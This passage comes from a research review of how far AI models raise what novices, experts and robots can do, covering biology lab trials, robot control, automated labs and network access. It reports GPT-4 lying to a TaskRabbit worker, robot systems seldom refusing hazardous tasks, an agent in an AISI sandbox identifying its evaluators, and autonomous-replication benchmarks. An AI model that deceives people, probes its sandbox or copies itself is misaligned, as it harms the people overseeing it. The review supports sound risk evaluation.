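Individual tasks gave some signs of a benefit. The model group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest for growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the difference on that task was statistically significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%, p = 0.025), but no other task showed a significant difference.

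After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a participant with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of at least some benefit is about 86%. They also divided four of the tasks into steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. Someone who never starts a task cannot reach its later steps, so an early lead tends to persist and the 21 steps are not separate pieces of evidence. They do suggest that AI helped people start tasks and get further before failing.

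Participants with access to models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while those without became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had looked more encouraging. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.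 After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded. Experts helped participants in both groups who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that such small studies concentrate on how models help people and where the models fail, because participants vary too much for significance tests to be informative.

### What each trial held fixed

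Giving a model to a novice who already has a browser raises both reasoning skill and information access, because the model supplies reasoning as well as stored facts. In terms of the eight-cell test, both February studies compare a cell where these two factors are low with one where both are high. Neither study includes a group that got better information without better reasoning, such as novices with an expert's written protocol and no model.

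Neither study varied actuation. Zhang and colleagues' tasks required almost none, since participants only had to type an answer. Hong and colleagues provided a great deal of it by giving both groups an equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, but the participants in both groups were untrained in laboratory work. The table shows where the main comparisons fall.

| Comparison | What both groups had | Actuation in both groups | Result without models | Result with models |
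|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, all tasks | The web | Typing | About 5% | Just over 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, long virology task | The web and the key paper | Typing | Score of 0.582 | Score of 0.534 |
| Hong and colleagues, core tasks | The web, including videos | Equipped laboratory, untrained hands | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | The web, including videos | Equipped laboratory, untrained hands | 55.3% | 68.8% |
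| Romero-Severson and colleagues, first attempt | The web, and experts when stuck | Equipped laboratory, untrained hands | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The studies in the laboratory and computer rows differ in their tasks, participants, duration and scoring as well as in actuation, so subtracting one set of results from the other does not isolate the effect of actuation. Estimating how actuation changes the value of a model requires one experiment that varies both actuation and access to the model.

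The long virology task comes closest to holding information fixed, though partly by accident. Zhang and colleagues gave all the human participants the published paper describing the method underlying the task, and novices then did about as well without models as with them. A good document seems to have replaced most of what the models offered on this task, as it would under the substitution rule. But only about 15 people took part, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions. No group worked without the paper, so the trial doesn't show whether models would have helped people who had to find it.

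The models that attempted the virology task alone did not receive the paper and had to find the literature. They also scored zero whenever they refused. Their results therefore can't be compared with the novices' to measure reasoning skill.

Hong and colleagues' design also leaves out work that a real attacker would have to do. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or buy anything, and they never combined the separate tasks into one project. Someone who succeeded at all three core tasks might therefore still be unable to make a virus from scratch. On the other hand, a real attacker could study at home, work for longer than eight weeks, and ask other people for help.

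### How much of the gap is chance

The laboratory trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Experts and forecasters in a companion survey also expected models to more than double the success rate. When only about 6% of participants succeed, one or two people can reverse the result. The researchers calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

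Low power can therefore explain why the trial didn't detect a moderate benefit, but not the whole difference between its result and the computer study's. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 participants would have succeeded instead of four. The upper limit of the pooled estimate, a success-rate ratio of 2.62, is also below the ratio of about 3.4 in Zhang and colleagues' study.

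Those ratios can't be large for a task that many people can already do. The starting success rate for growing cells was 55.3%, so even universal success would have been only 1.8 times as high. Odds have no such ceiling, and models multiplied the odds of success at that task by about 1.8, still well below 4.16. On this evidence, mid-2025 models probably helped novices in the laboratory, but probably by much less than they helped novices answer questions.

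### Failures of planning and failures of technique

The usual explanation for the gap is that models provide information while laboratory work requires practical skill. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this distinction has framed the literature from the start. The distinction has no obvious place for errors in the model's reasoning, which turned out to matter a great deal.

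In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and at RAND re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) concentrates on the DNA task. Before starting the lab work for this task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method for joining them. They could do this entirely on a computer, where the models ought to have been most useful.

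By the original count, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 of them succeeded. This gap overstates how many failed at the lab work itself, because many had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four chose the right pieces but the wrong method, which left 29 whose plan could have worked.

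The chance of success can then be broken down in order, with each step conditional on the one before:

60/77 × 29/60 × 12/29 = 12/77

About 78% of the group requested materials. Of those, 48% had a workable plan, and 41% of the people with a workable plan carried it out successfully. Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had an unworkable plan, and 17 had a workable plan but failed while carrying it out, so more people failed at planning than at technique.

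If everyone who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic because the people who found the right plan despite the models' mistakes may also have been more careful at the bench. As Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, the others might have failed there even with correct advice.

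Wrong advice from models also can't explain why the internet group found the task hard, since those participants had no models. They did slightly better than the model group at assembling DNA. The transcripts help to explain why the model group did no better than the internet group on a step that needed no manual skill.

Zhang and colleagues' study included a coding task from the test set *ABC-Bench* (2026) on breaking genes into fragments. Novices with models scored 77.8% on it, compared with 16.7% for those without. As in the laboratory study, the task involved computer work on pieces of DNA, and the models came from the same generation. However, the participants in Zhang's study could program and were told exactly what to produce. In the laboratory, participants first had to realise that choosing the pieces required careful analysis of their sequences, and then give the model what it needed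 to do that analysis. Recognising the need for this analysis may account for much of the difference between a good score and a failed experiment.

### The argument over tacit knowledge

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 did not carry it out, so technique mattered too. This result is less reassuring if the missing skill can be learned quickly.

One view is that learning laboratory skills takes a long time and requires other people. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that living organisms behave unpredictably and that a lack of specialised knowledge is the greatest obstacle to making weapons from them. Olvera applies a similar argument to AI in *Tacit Knowledge*. On this view, delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and on the look and feel of the materials, and people learn these from a mentor at the bench rather than from text.

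Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. With colleagues at SecureBio who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience, they estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. If so, the need for expert judgement is a real barrier to harder work, but an attacker may not need to do that work.

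Jia and colleagues point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who enter a yearly competition to engineer living things. This is good evidence that beginners can learn the basics, but most of those students have teachers and teammates. Hong and colleagues' trial is a better test because its participants had neither.

The trial's results support each side on different tasks. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, and Hong and colleagues had regarded it as the kind of task that people learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model. Few participants finished the full core sequence, but each had only 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work. Jia and colleagues estimate that this is enough time to learn manual techniques but barely enough to learn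 to run a complicated protocol reliably. A longer trial would show whether the other participants could have finished with more time.

The popularity of YouTube also complicates the claim that people can't learn practical skills without a teacher. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what a healthy sample looks like, which a written protocol conveys poorly. Revill and Jefferson had argued, before the current models, that information and communications technology was eroding some aspects of tacit knowledge. Both groups in the trial had access to videos, so the benefit of watching them raised the baseline and did not appear as uplift from AI. A model might have added little for someone who could watch the procedure, even if it would have been quite useful to someone with only a textbook.

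The Los Alamos researchers had less success with a model that worked through speech and video. In preliminary tests, people found it distracting and mostly relied on its text. Its instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Replacing it with o1 and its research mode seemed to fix this, though users complained that the answers were long and slowed them down. Facts about the particular machine in use fall under information access, and a general model can easily lack them even when its knowledge of biology is good.

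### How well people use the models

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study would often have scored higher by copying a good model's answer. Most (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. In the laboratory, however, deferring to the models that chose the wrong DNA would have led to worse results. Novices do best by trusting a model only where it is reliable, but those who can't judge its advice have little way of knowing where that is.

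Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Among those who reported 100% confidence, participants with models were right about 45% of the time and participants without them about 35%. A confident mistake that would lose one question on a written test can waste a week in a laboratory if it leads someone to grow the wrong culture.

Participants may have left useful features of the models unused. About 40% of the model group in the laboratory never uploaded pictures, which might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But those who uploaded more pictures were no more successful at growing cells, and neither were those who used the models more. This is evidence against the simple idea that more use would have meant more success, but it doesn't show that the help was useless, because struggling participants may have asked for more of it.

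Luca Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, explains in a post for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's skill in using it. They may therefore underestimate what the same model could do for a practised user, or after other companies have built better tools around it. Righetti thinks the trials should be used alongside other evidence, not instead of it.

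In the internet group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The relationship was about as strong in the model group but was not statistically significant there. Models did not visibly make up for users' weaker reasoning, but the trial was too small to rule out that they did.

### Trials with experts

Experts may gain less from a model than novices because they already know more, or they may gain more because they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. In the first large comparison, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on planning tasks. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. This weakly suggests that experts gain more, but neither increase was statistically significant.

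Later models have produced clearer effects. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a 2025 trial in which biologists with PhDs did 1.97 times as well on a virus reconstruction task with the model as with the internet alone. In trials with 33 PhD biologists for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (2026), the average score was 64% of the available marks with the model and 37% without it. Even the best plans had faults that kept them from being fully viable.

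These experts wrote plans and did no laboratory work, so their results belong with the computer studies in the factorial table. They still help interpret the laboratory results, because an experienced biologist already has the technique that most of Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. If such a biologist needs a better plan, uplift in planning could carry over into practice much more fully than it did for novices. A trial of novices can't test this, and although Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit from models, nearly all of their participants had very little experience.

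METR's post calls for starting pilot studies with experts now but acknowledges that they will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, there is no established measure of success for novel work, and the work itself may be dangerous to study.

### Newer models

The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and its participants got GPT-5 only for the last part. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, so its result already described an older generation when it appeared. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed forecasters and biosecurity experts, who had this result to consider when judging the risk.

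Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the DNA task. The models also handle badly written prompts better, and novices often write such prompts. This suggests that repeating the trial would show more uplift, at least on the planning step. However, this prediction is based on the quality of the advice, and no novice in that analysis followed the new advice in the laboratory.

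Newer models are also getting better at interpreting laboratory results, which a laboratory assistant would need to do. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks that require models to interpret raw data from routine experiments, and reports improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Such tasks are closer than textbook questions to what a struggling novice would ask a model. However, they don't test whether the novice can notice the problem, record it properly and act on the answer.

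With perfect advice from a model, many of the 31 people whose plans for the DNA task were wrong could have succeeded. The advice would have done less for the 17 who had a workable plan but failed anyway, unless the model could also help them find their mistakes from photographs and test results. As advice improves, technique should account for a growing share of the remaining failures. A second trial with a better model could therefore find both more uplift than the first and stronger evidence that practical skill is a barrier.

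### The groups that a better trial would add

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test some of the conditions that neither February study tested. One group could receive a correct protocol written by an expert and have internet access but no model. If this group did as well as the group with a model, information would account for most of the model's benefit. If the model group did better, the advantage would probably come from the model's ability to adapt the plan and diagnose failures. Another group could consist of experienced technicians who know nothing about the particular task. Comparing their gain from a model with the novices' gain would show how much technique changes the value of good advice. A laboratory robot could replace the technicians in some tasks, and *ABC-Bench* includes a first attempt at this.

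Each extra group of participants would enlarge an already demanding experiment. The eight-week trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, although Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. Adding a newer model to an existing trial is comparatively easy, because recruitment and setup make up most of the cost. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker written tests that companies can repeat for every model. If a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, a trial result that arrives months later comes too late to change that decision.

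## Robots, automated laboratories and hired people as means of acting

An experimenter can measure how much a means of acting adds to what a model can do by keeping the model the same and changing what it controls. The laboratory trials with novices did not do this, but *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers, did. It gave twelve models control of several robot bodies, mostly in simulation. That control ranged from setting the force on each joint to sending commands such as "walk forward" to a controller that somebody else had trained.

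### The same model with different controls

One set of tests used a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, with tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. When language models moved the gripper themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. The researchers then added a vision-language-action model (VLA), a separate network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement the VLA proposed. Every language model succeeded far more often with the VLA than without it.

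Most of that improvement came from the VLA, which did better alone than when supervised by any of the language models. Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the study, did worse than two older Claude models because it overrode too many of the VLA's good suggestions. But on three new tasks that the VLA could never complete alone, Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The pair's score on familiar tasks therefore mainly measures the VLA controller. A threat model still needs that score, since anyone who connects a language model to a robot will probably add a controller too. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation understates what it could do as part of a robotic system.

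Speed also limits how well models can control robots. Keeping a legged robot upright requires roughly 83 commands a second, but a model that answers without extended reasoning produces one every few seconds. The researchers therefore paused the legged-robot simulations while the model prepared its next command. Even with these pauses, no model got the humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

Small amounts of information made a large difference. The researchers gave the models a cursor they could use to identify an object in the arm's camera image and find out how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks from 6% to 32%. A compass reading helped every model that steered a four-legged robot, but colouring the camera image by distance helped little. More reasoning usually helped little too. Across reasoning budgets, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8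 and 40.4 out of 100 on the steering tasks, though Mythos Preview ranged from 40.2 to 54.1.

The study also included a version of the pinball problem, in which a model had to keep a ball in the air with a set of flippers. Every model did badly when it moved the flippers itself. The game waited for each command, so time pressure can't explain this. GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a separate controller to play well. So a model may be able to build a means of acting that works much better than its direct control, and a test of direct control alone would miss this.

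### What robots can do with the newest models

Later models are much better. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, tested models on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and attempted the task in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts across the ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 came second with 43.

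The robot often failed at tasks that require less thought than those it completed. Astra added numbers on an abacus and played melodies on a toy piano without failing. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and no attempt ended with any laundry in the washing machine. These failures probably came from imprecise control of the hands or inaccurate estimates of where the objects were, and clearly not from a lack of knowledge about what to do.

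Results on real hardware are also improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports a test by XDOF, a robotics company, in which a two-armed robot attempts 16 tasks 30 times each. The average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which combines many robot benchmarks into an index, estimates that the best system's relative capability rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

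XDOF's improvement makes the three factors harder to separate. The robot can exert the same forces as before, so in one sense its actuation has not changed, but a better model accomplishes more with the same hardware. An evaluator who writes "robot arm: yes" in a list of a system's affordances records the hardware but not what the system can do with it. A new model can therefore make the entry misleading even if the arm is unchanged.

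*全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, an article by 新智元, describes tests in which researchers removed one kind of information at a time. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58. In another task, the model had to put blocks into a box in four layouts. It succeeded in all four when it had a record of its earlier actions, but in only two without one. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

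The article also describes a model that recognised a cooking pot but grasped it awkwardly. When the researchers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. Since the hint fixed the failure, the model had lacked information. A person would hardly count "hold a pot by its handles" as information, which suggests that a list of the facts needed for a physical task can leave out a lot.

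Factory results look much better, partly because the work is narrower. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, a VLA that controlled humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a second model tracked the overall job, and the two models together succeeded 96% of the time. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials, or the speed of the line.

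A 96% success rate can still be too low for a long job. If that rate applies to each bracket and failures are independent, a robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without a mistake only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists lower rates for other tasks: 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An attack in which many physical steps must all succeed would face the same compounding risk of failure, though the risk would be lower if the attacker could retry failed steps.

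Specialised robot models usually learn from human demonstrations. According to a researcher interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, someone operates the robot by remote control hundreds of times for a task, and a model learns from the recordings. This makes it hard for anyone to get a robot to do something unusual. General-purpose models that can work out a new task after five practice attempts make it easier.

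### People, models and an unfamiliar robot

Before a model can control a robot, somebody has to connect the two, which can be harder than it sounds. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided eight of the company's researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two equal teams. Each team had to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Both had internet access and the same kind of robot, but only one could use Claude.

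The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot and its sensors. Online sources described several methods and included some wrong advice, which led the other team to give up on the easiest method until the organisers gave them a hint. Both teams could read these sources, and Claude helped people choose among them, so on this step it mostly added reasoning skill rather than access to documents.

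The team without Claude was faster at some things, including writing its control program, though that program was harder to use. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, and some of that code was a distraction. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't give a precise estimate of uplift. All the participants used Claude every day at work, so those who lost it may have been unusually disoriented.

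In a June 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, also called *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same robot without a human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average, compared with 181 minutes for the team with the older Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The older model could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

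Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball roughly towards home, but it couldn't correct small errors as the ball rolled. People using a hand-held controller had managed this after some practice. Ilie and colleagues think a current model could succeed with more time and supporting software, because a colleague with robotics experience had written a program that did.

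Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* examines how one weak step can hold back a whole task. A model had to fly a drone through an office, find a particular person and follow them. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, split the job into five parts and set a standard for each, based on solutions its staff had written with the help of coding agents. Claude Fable 5 met the standard on four parts. On the other, building a three-dimensional map of the office from video, it reached only about 47% of the standard. When it flew the real drone, it steered into a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

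This is close to the weakest-link rule. Getting better at following people would not have helped a drone that could not leave the room, whereas a better map could suddenly make the whole task possible. Until then, a test that reported only whether the drone completed the mission would show no progress. Reliability also lags behind best performance. In ten simulated runs, Fable 5 met the standard at least once on four parts of the task, but its average met the standard on only three.

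Robots also cost more than people for most jobs. According to an index built by Anthropic, today's robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, mostly in limited settings, but compete on cost for just 0.3% of them. Cost may deter an attacker less than a business, because an attacker might need a robot only once, but the figures suggest that a model that needed a physical task done would usually do better to pay someone.

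### Laboratories that return results

A laboratory gives a model both actuation and information, because every experiment changes something and returns a measurement. The model sends in a protocol or a list of mixtures to try, and gets back data it can use to plan the next round.

OpenAI has tested GPT-5 on laboratory experiments carried out by people and by machines. In a December 2025 study with the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard molecular biology procedure, people carried them out, and the results went back to the model. The best version was 79 times as efficient as the original. In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks described connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where people still prepared and loaded the materials. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

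Both tasks suited a closed loop because each had a harmless, well-understood procedure and a single number to improve. A project whose success takes months to measure, or can't be measured safely, would gain much less from one. The results also reflect both the model's reasoning and a great deal of testing. An experimenter could measure what the reasoning added by giving an ordinary optimisation program the same number of reactions, and what the feedback added by running GPT-5 again with the results withheld.

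A study of computer-designed viruses by King and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026, relied heavily on physical testing. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They filtered the candidates by computer, made and tested nearly 300, and found that 16 worked.

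That is a success rate of about 5%, even after filtering. If each design independently had that chance of working, a laboratory that could make only ten would have had about a 42% chance of getting at least one that worked, and one that could make 50 about a 94% chance. A better design model would raise the success rate per attempt, and a better-equipped laboratory would raise the number of attempts, so to some extent each can replace the other, though a higher success rate doesn't help someone who cannot make and test even one design.

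King and colleagues were experts who specially adapted the models and did the laboratory work. CSIS therefore finds it hard to argue that a novice or an AI agent acting alone will soon be able to make a biological weapon this way, and thinks the advance matters more for well-resourced laboratories and trained insiders. That seems right for the physical work, because the novices in the eight-week trial struggled with much more routine tasks. It is less certain for the design work, because the specialised models and filters are software that others can copy.

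### Buying things and hiring people

The oldest way for a program to act in the world is to send somebody a message. The program provides text and perhaps a payment, and the recipient decides what to do. Because the recipient has eyesight, common sense and steady hands, the model can get a dishwasher loaded without solving any of the problems that the simulated humanoid failed to solve.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes a well-known early example. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The model had no way of using the site itself, so the researchers who ran the test operated the browser for it. The example is decent evidence that GPT-4 could produce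 a plausible lie, but it does little to show that the model could hire people on its own.

Anthropic and Andon Labs gave a model more means of acting in Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human intervention, which Andon Labs had previously tested only with a simulated vending machine. Claude looked for suppliers, answered customers, set prices and managed stock, while people did the physical work.

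The first phase of Project Vend lost money. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the model could handle the individual jobs, but its mistakes added up and customers found ways to get discounts. These problems held it back, rather than a lack of access to money or workers. The model could not resist persuasion from some customers, and acting through people exposes a model to this in a way that controlling a robot arm does not.

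Business improved in the second phase, but Anthropic and Andon Labs had introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and additional roles together, so nobody can tell which change helped. Running the new model with the old tools, and the old model with the new tools, would have helped separate the effect of the model from that of the tools.

A shop also has an honest purpose, and its suppliers expect strangers to order drinks and snacks. They would look harder at an order for something dangerous. A model's success in buying ordinary goods is therefore an upper limit on its likely success in buying restricted ones, because sellers of restricted goods check who is buying. However, somebody who divides a job among several workers may be able to hide its purpose from each of them. Neither Project Vend nor the TaskRabbit example tested whether people would notice a harmful purpose.

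### Controls that limit action

Refusal training changes a model's propensity to carry out dangerous requests but leaves its means of acting in place. In September 2026, Robocurve, which tests robots, asked three AI systems to carry out five deliberately hazardous tasks with real robot arms. The systems explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task (Popular AI, 2026, *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*). One of the systems was a specialised robot model, which may never have learned to refuse anything.

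Models that behave well in conversation also do not always behave as well when controlling robots. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) presented Claude models with the same everyday situations as text and through a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but when controlling the robot, Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower. Many of the failures came from misunderstanding the surroundings, which can keep a model from detecting that a request is dangerous and refusing it.

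Limits built into equipment apply whatever the model decides. A machine can cap its speed and force or stop when a person comes near, and a payment system can cap spending or wait for a person to approve each purchase. Berman and colleagues want better ways to let a system move some objects while preventing it from moving others. Human approval is the simplest limit, but Anthropic and Andon Labs expect pressure to drop it once models become reliable, because people will start to see it as a burden. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay published at MIT, suggests that any robot connected to the internet may soon be a tool for AI agents. If so, robot owners as well as AI developers will have to set these limits.

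DNA synthesis screening is the most important control of this kind in biology. Laboratories usually order DNA from companies that make it to order. A company that screens compares each ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening is applied when a digital design is about to be made into physical material, and it works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the design. It doesn't make any model less capable or remove any information from the internet.

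Sequence screening protects people only if the company that receives the order does it. Screening is also harder when a new design resembles nothing on the company's list, so progress in genome design could weaken a control that was meant to be independent of design skill. Checking customers helps here because it can flag a suspicious buyer whatever the sequence looks like.

US rules on screening are unsettled. CSIS reports that the Department of Health and Human Services released a screening framework in 2023. A revised version was due in August 2025 but was still unfinished a year later. At that point, threat models could not rely on US policy to ensure that every supplier screened its orders. CSIS recommends extending the framework to private as well as public laboratories.

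### Danger thresholds and physical reach

No company appears to have published a danger threshold that a robot score, a shop's profits or a result from an automated laboratory would trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers revised thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Both activities require some actuation, since even a software researcher needs computers, but the robot tests do not measure that kind of actuation.

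Anthropic's evaluations for AI research include one robot task, in which the model has to train a controller for a four-legged robot. Evaluators have judged the result in simulation. A high score would show that the model is good at machine learning, but not that it could connect to a real robot and use it, which *Project Fetch* measured. After the first *Project Fetch*, Anthropic wrote that it would need to watch for abrupt improvement in robotics if its models came close to automating AI research, but it did not name a score at which it would act differently.

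There is a reasonable case for leaving robots out of misuse thresholds. The user can do the physical work, so a model's score at loading a dishwasher hardly affects what the two can do together. The case is weaker for a model acting alone, because assessments of that risk often rely on people having to do the physical work. CSIS recommends that evaluators state which human interventions and physical constraints remain between a model and a harmful outcome. Evaluators could then use the robot and laboratory results to check regularly whether those constraints still hold.

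## Computer networks, where a model can gain information and access by itself

Information access and actuation are harder to separate on a computer network than in physical work. The connection that lets a model read a file may also let it change the file, and both commands are lines of text, which language models write well. To act on a network, a model often needs only the connection it already has, while physical work requires a robot, a laboratory or a willing person.

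A password is both information and a means of access, because anyone who knows it can do whatever its owner can do. Attempts to act also return information, since even a failed login shows that the password was wrong. In decision-process terms, one command can both change the state of the world and produce the next observation, and a successful command may let the model observe and do more afterwards. Reasoning skill matters at every step, because the model has to notice what it has found and work out where to use it.

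### How access grows

Sharkey and colleagues' reachable capabilities include what a system could do with any further affordances it is in a position to obtain. On a network, a system can obtain affordances repeatedly. If A₀ is the access a model starts with, and G(A) is the further access it can gain by using A, then each round gives

Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ G(Aₖ)

The process stops when a round adds nothing new. The model's reachable capabilities are whatever it can do with the final set. Better reasoning enlarges G, so two models that start with the same permissions can end up with very different access.

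Suppose an agent can read one employee's mailbox. An old message contains the password to a shared drive, a document on the drive explains how to log in to a server, and a file on the server contains the password to the company's backups. A model that spots and uses each of these three items half the time reaches the backups in 12.5% of attempts. A model that does so 90% of the time reaches them in 73%. An evaluator who listed only starting permissions would describe the two models identically. Deleting the message, the document or the file would stop both models.

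Evaluators can also be wrong about what a model starts with. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described running the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox. Although staff had taken countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Tests that divide the path into parts

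AISI published RepliBench in spring 2025 to test for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps the copies running without human help. The benchmark divides this into obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power and money, and persisting on the new machines. To test one part, evaluators have to supply what the other parts would have produced. For example, when they test persistence, they start the model on a machine that it might not have been able to rent by itself.

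The parts also affect one another. Money buys computing power, and a model with computing power may be able to earn money, so a low score on one part may hold a model back less than the weakest-link rule implies. Obtaining the weights is not a barrier for an open-weight model, because anyone can download them.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach to deliberate attacks. It examines every phase of the attack chain, partly to help defenders decide where to concentrate.

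AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, combine the phases. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company with about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps to copy data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones, so a model that doesn't finish still gets credit for its progress. The speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that an agent has to find weaknesses in one part of the network and use them in another.

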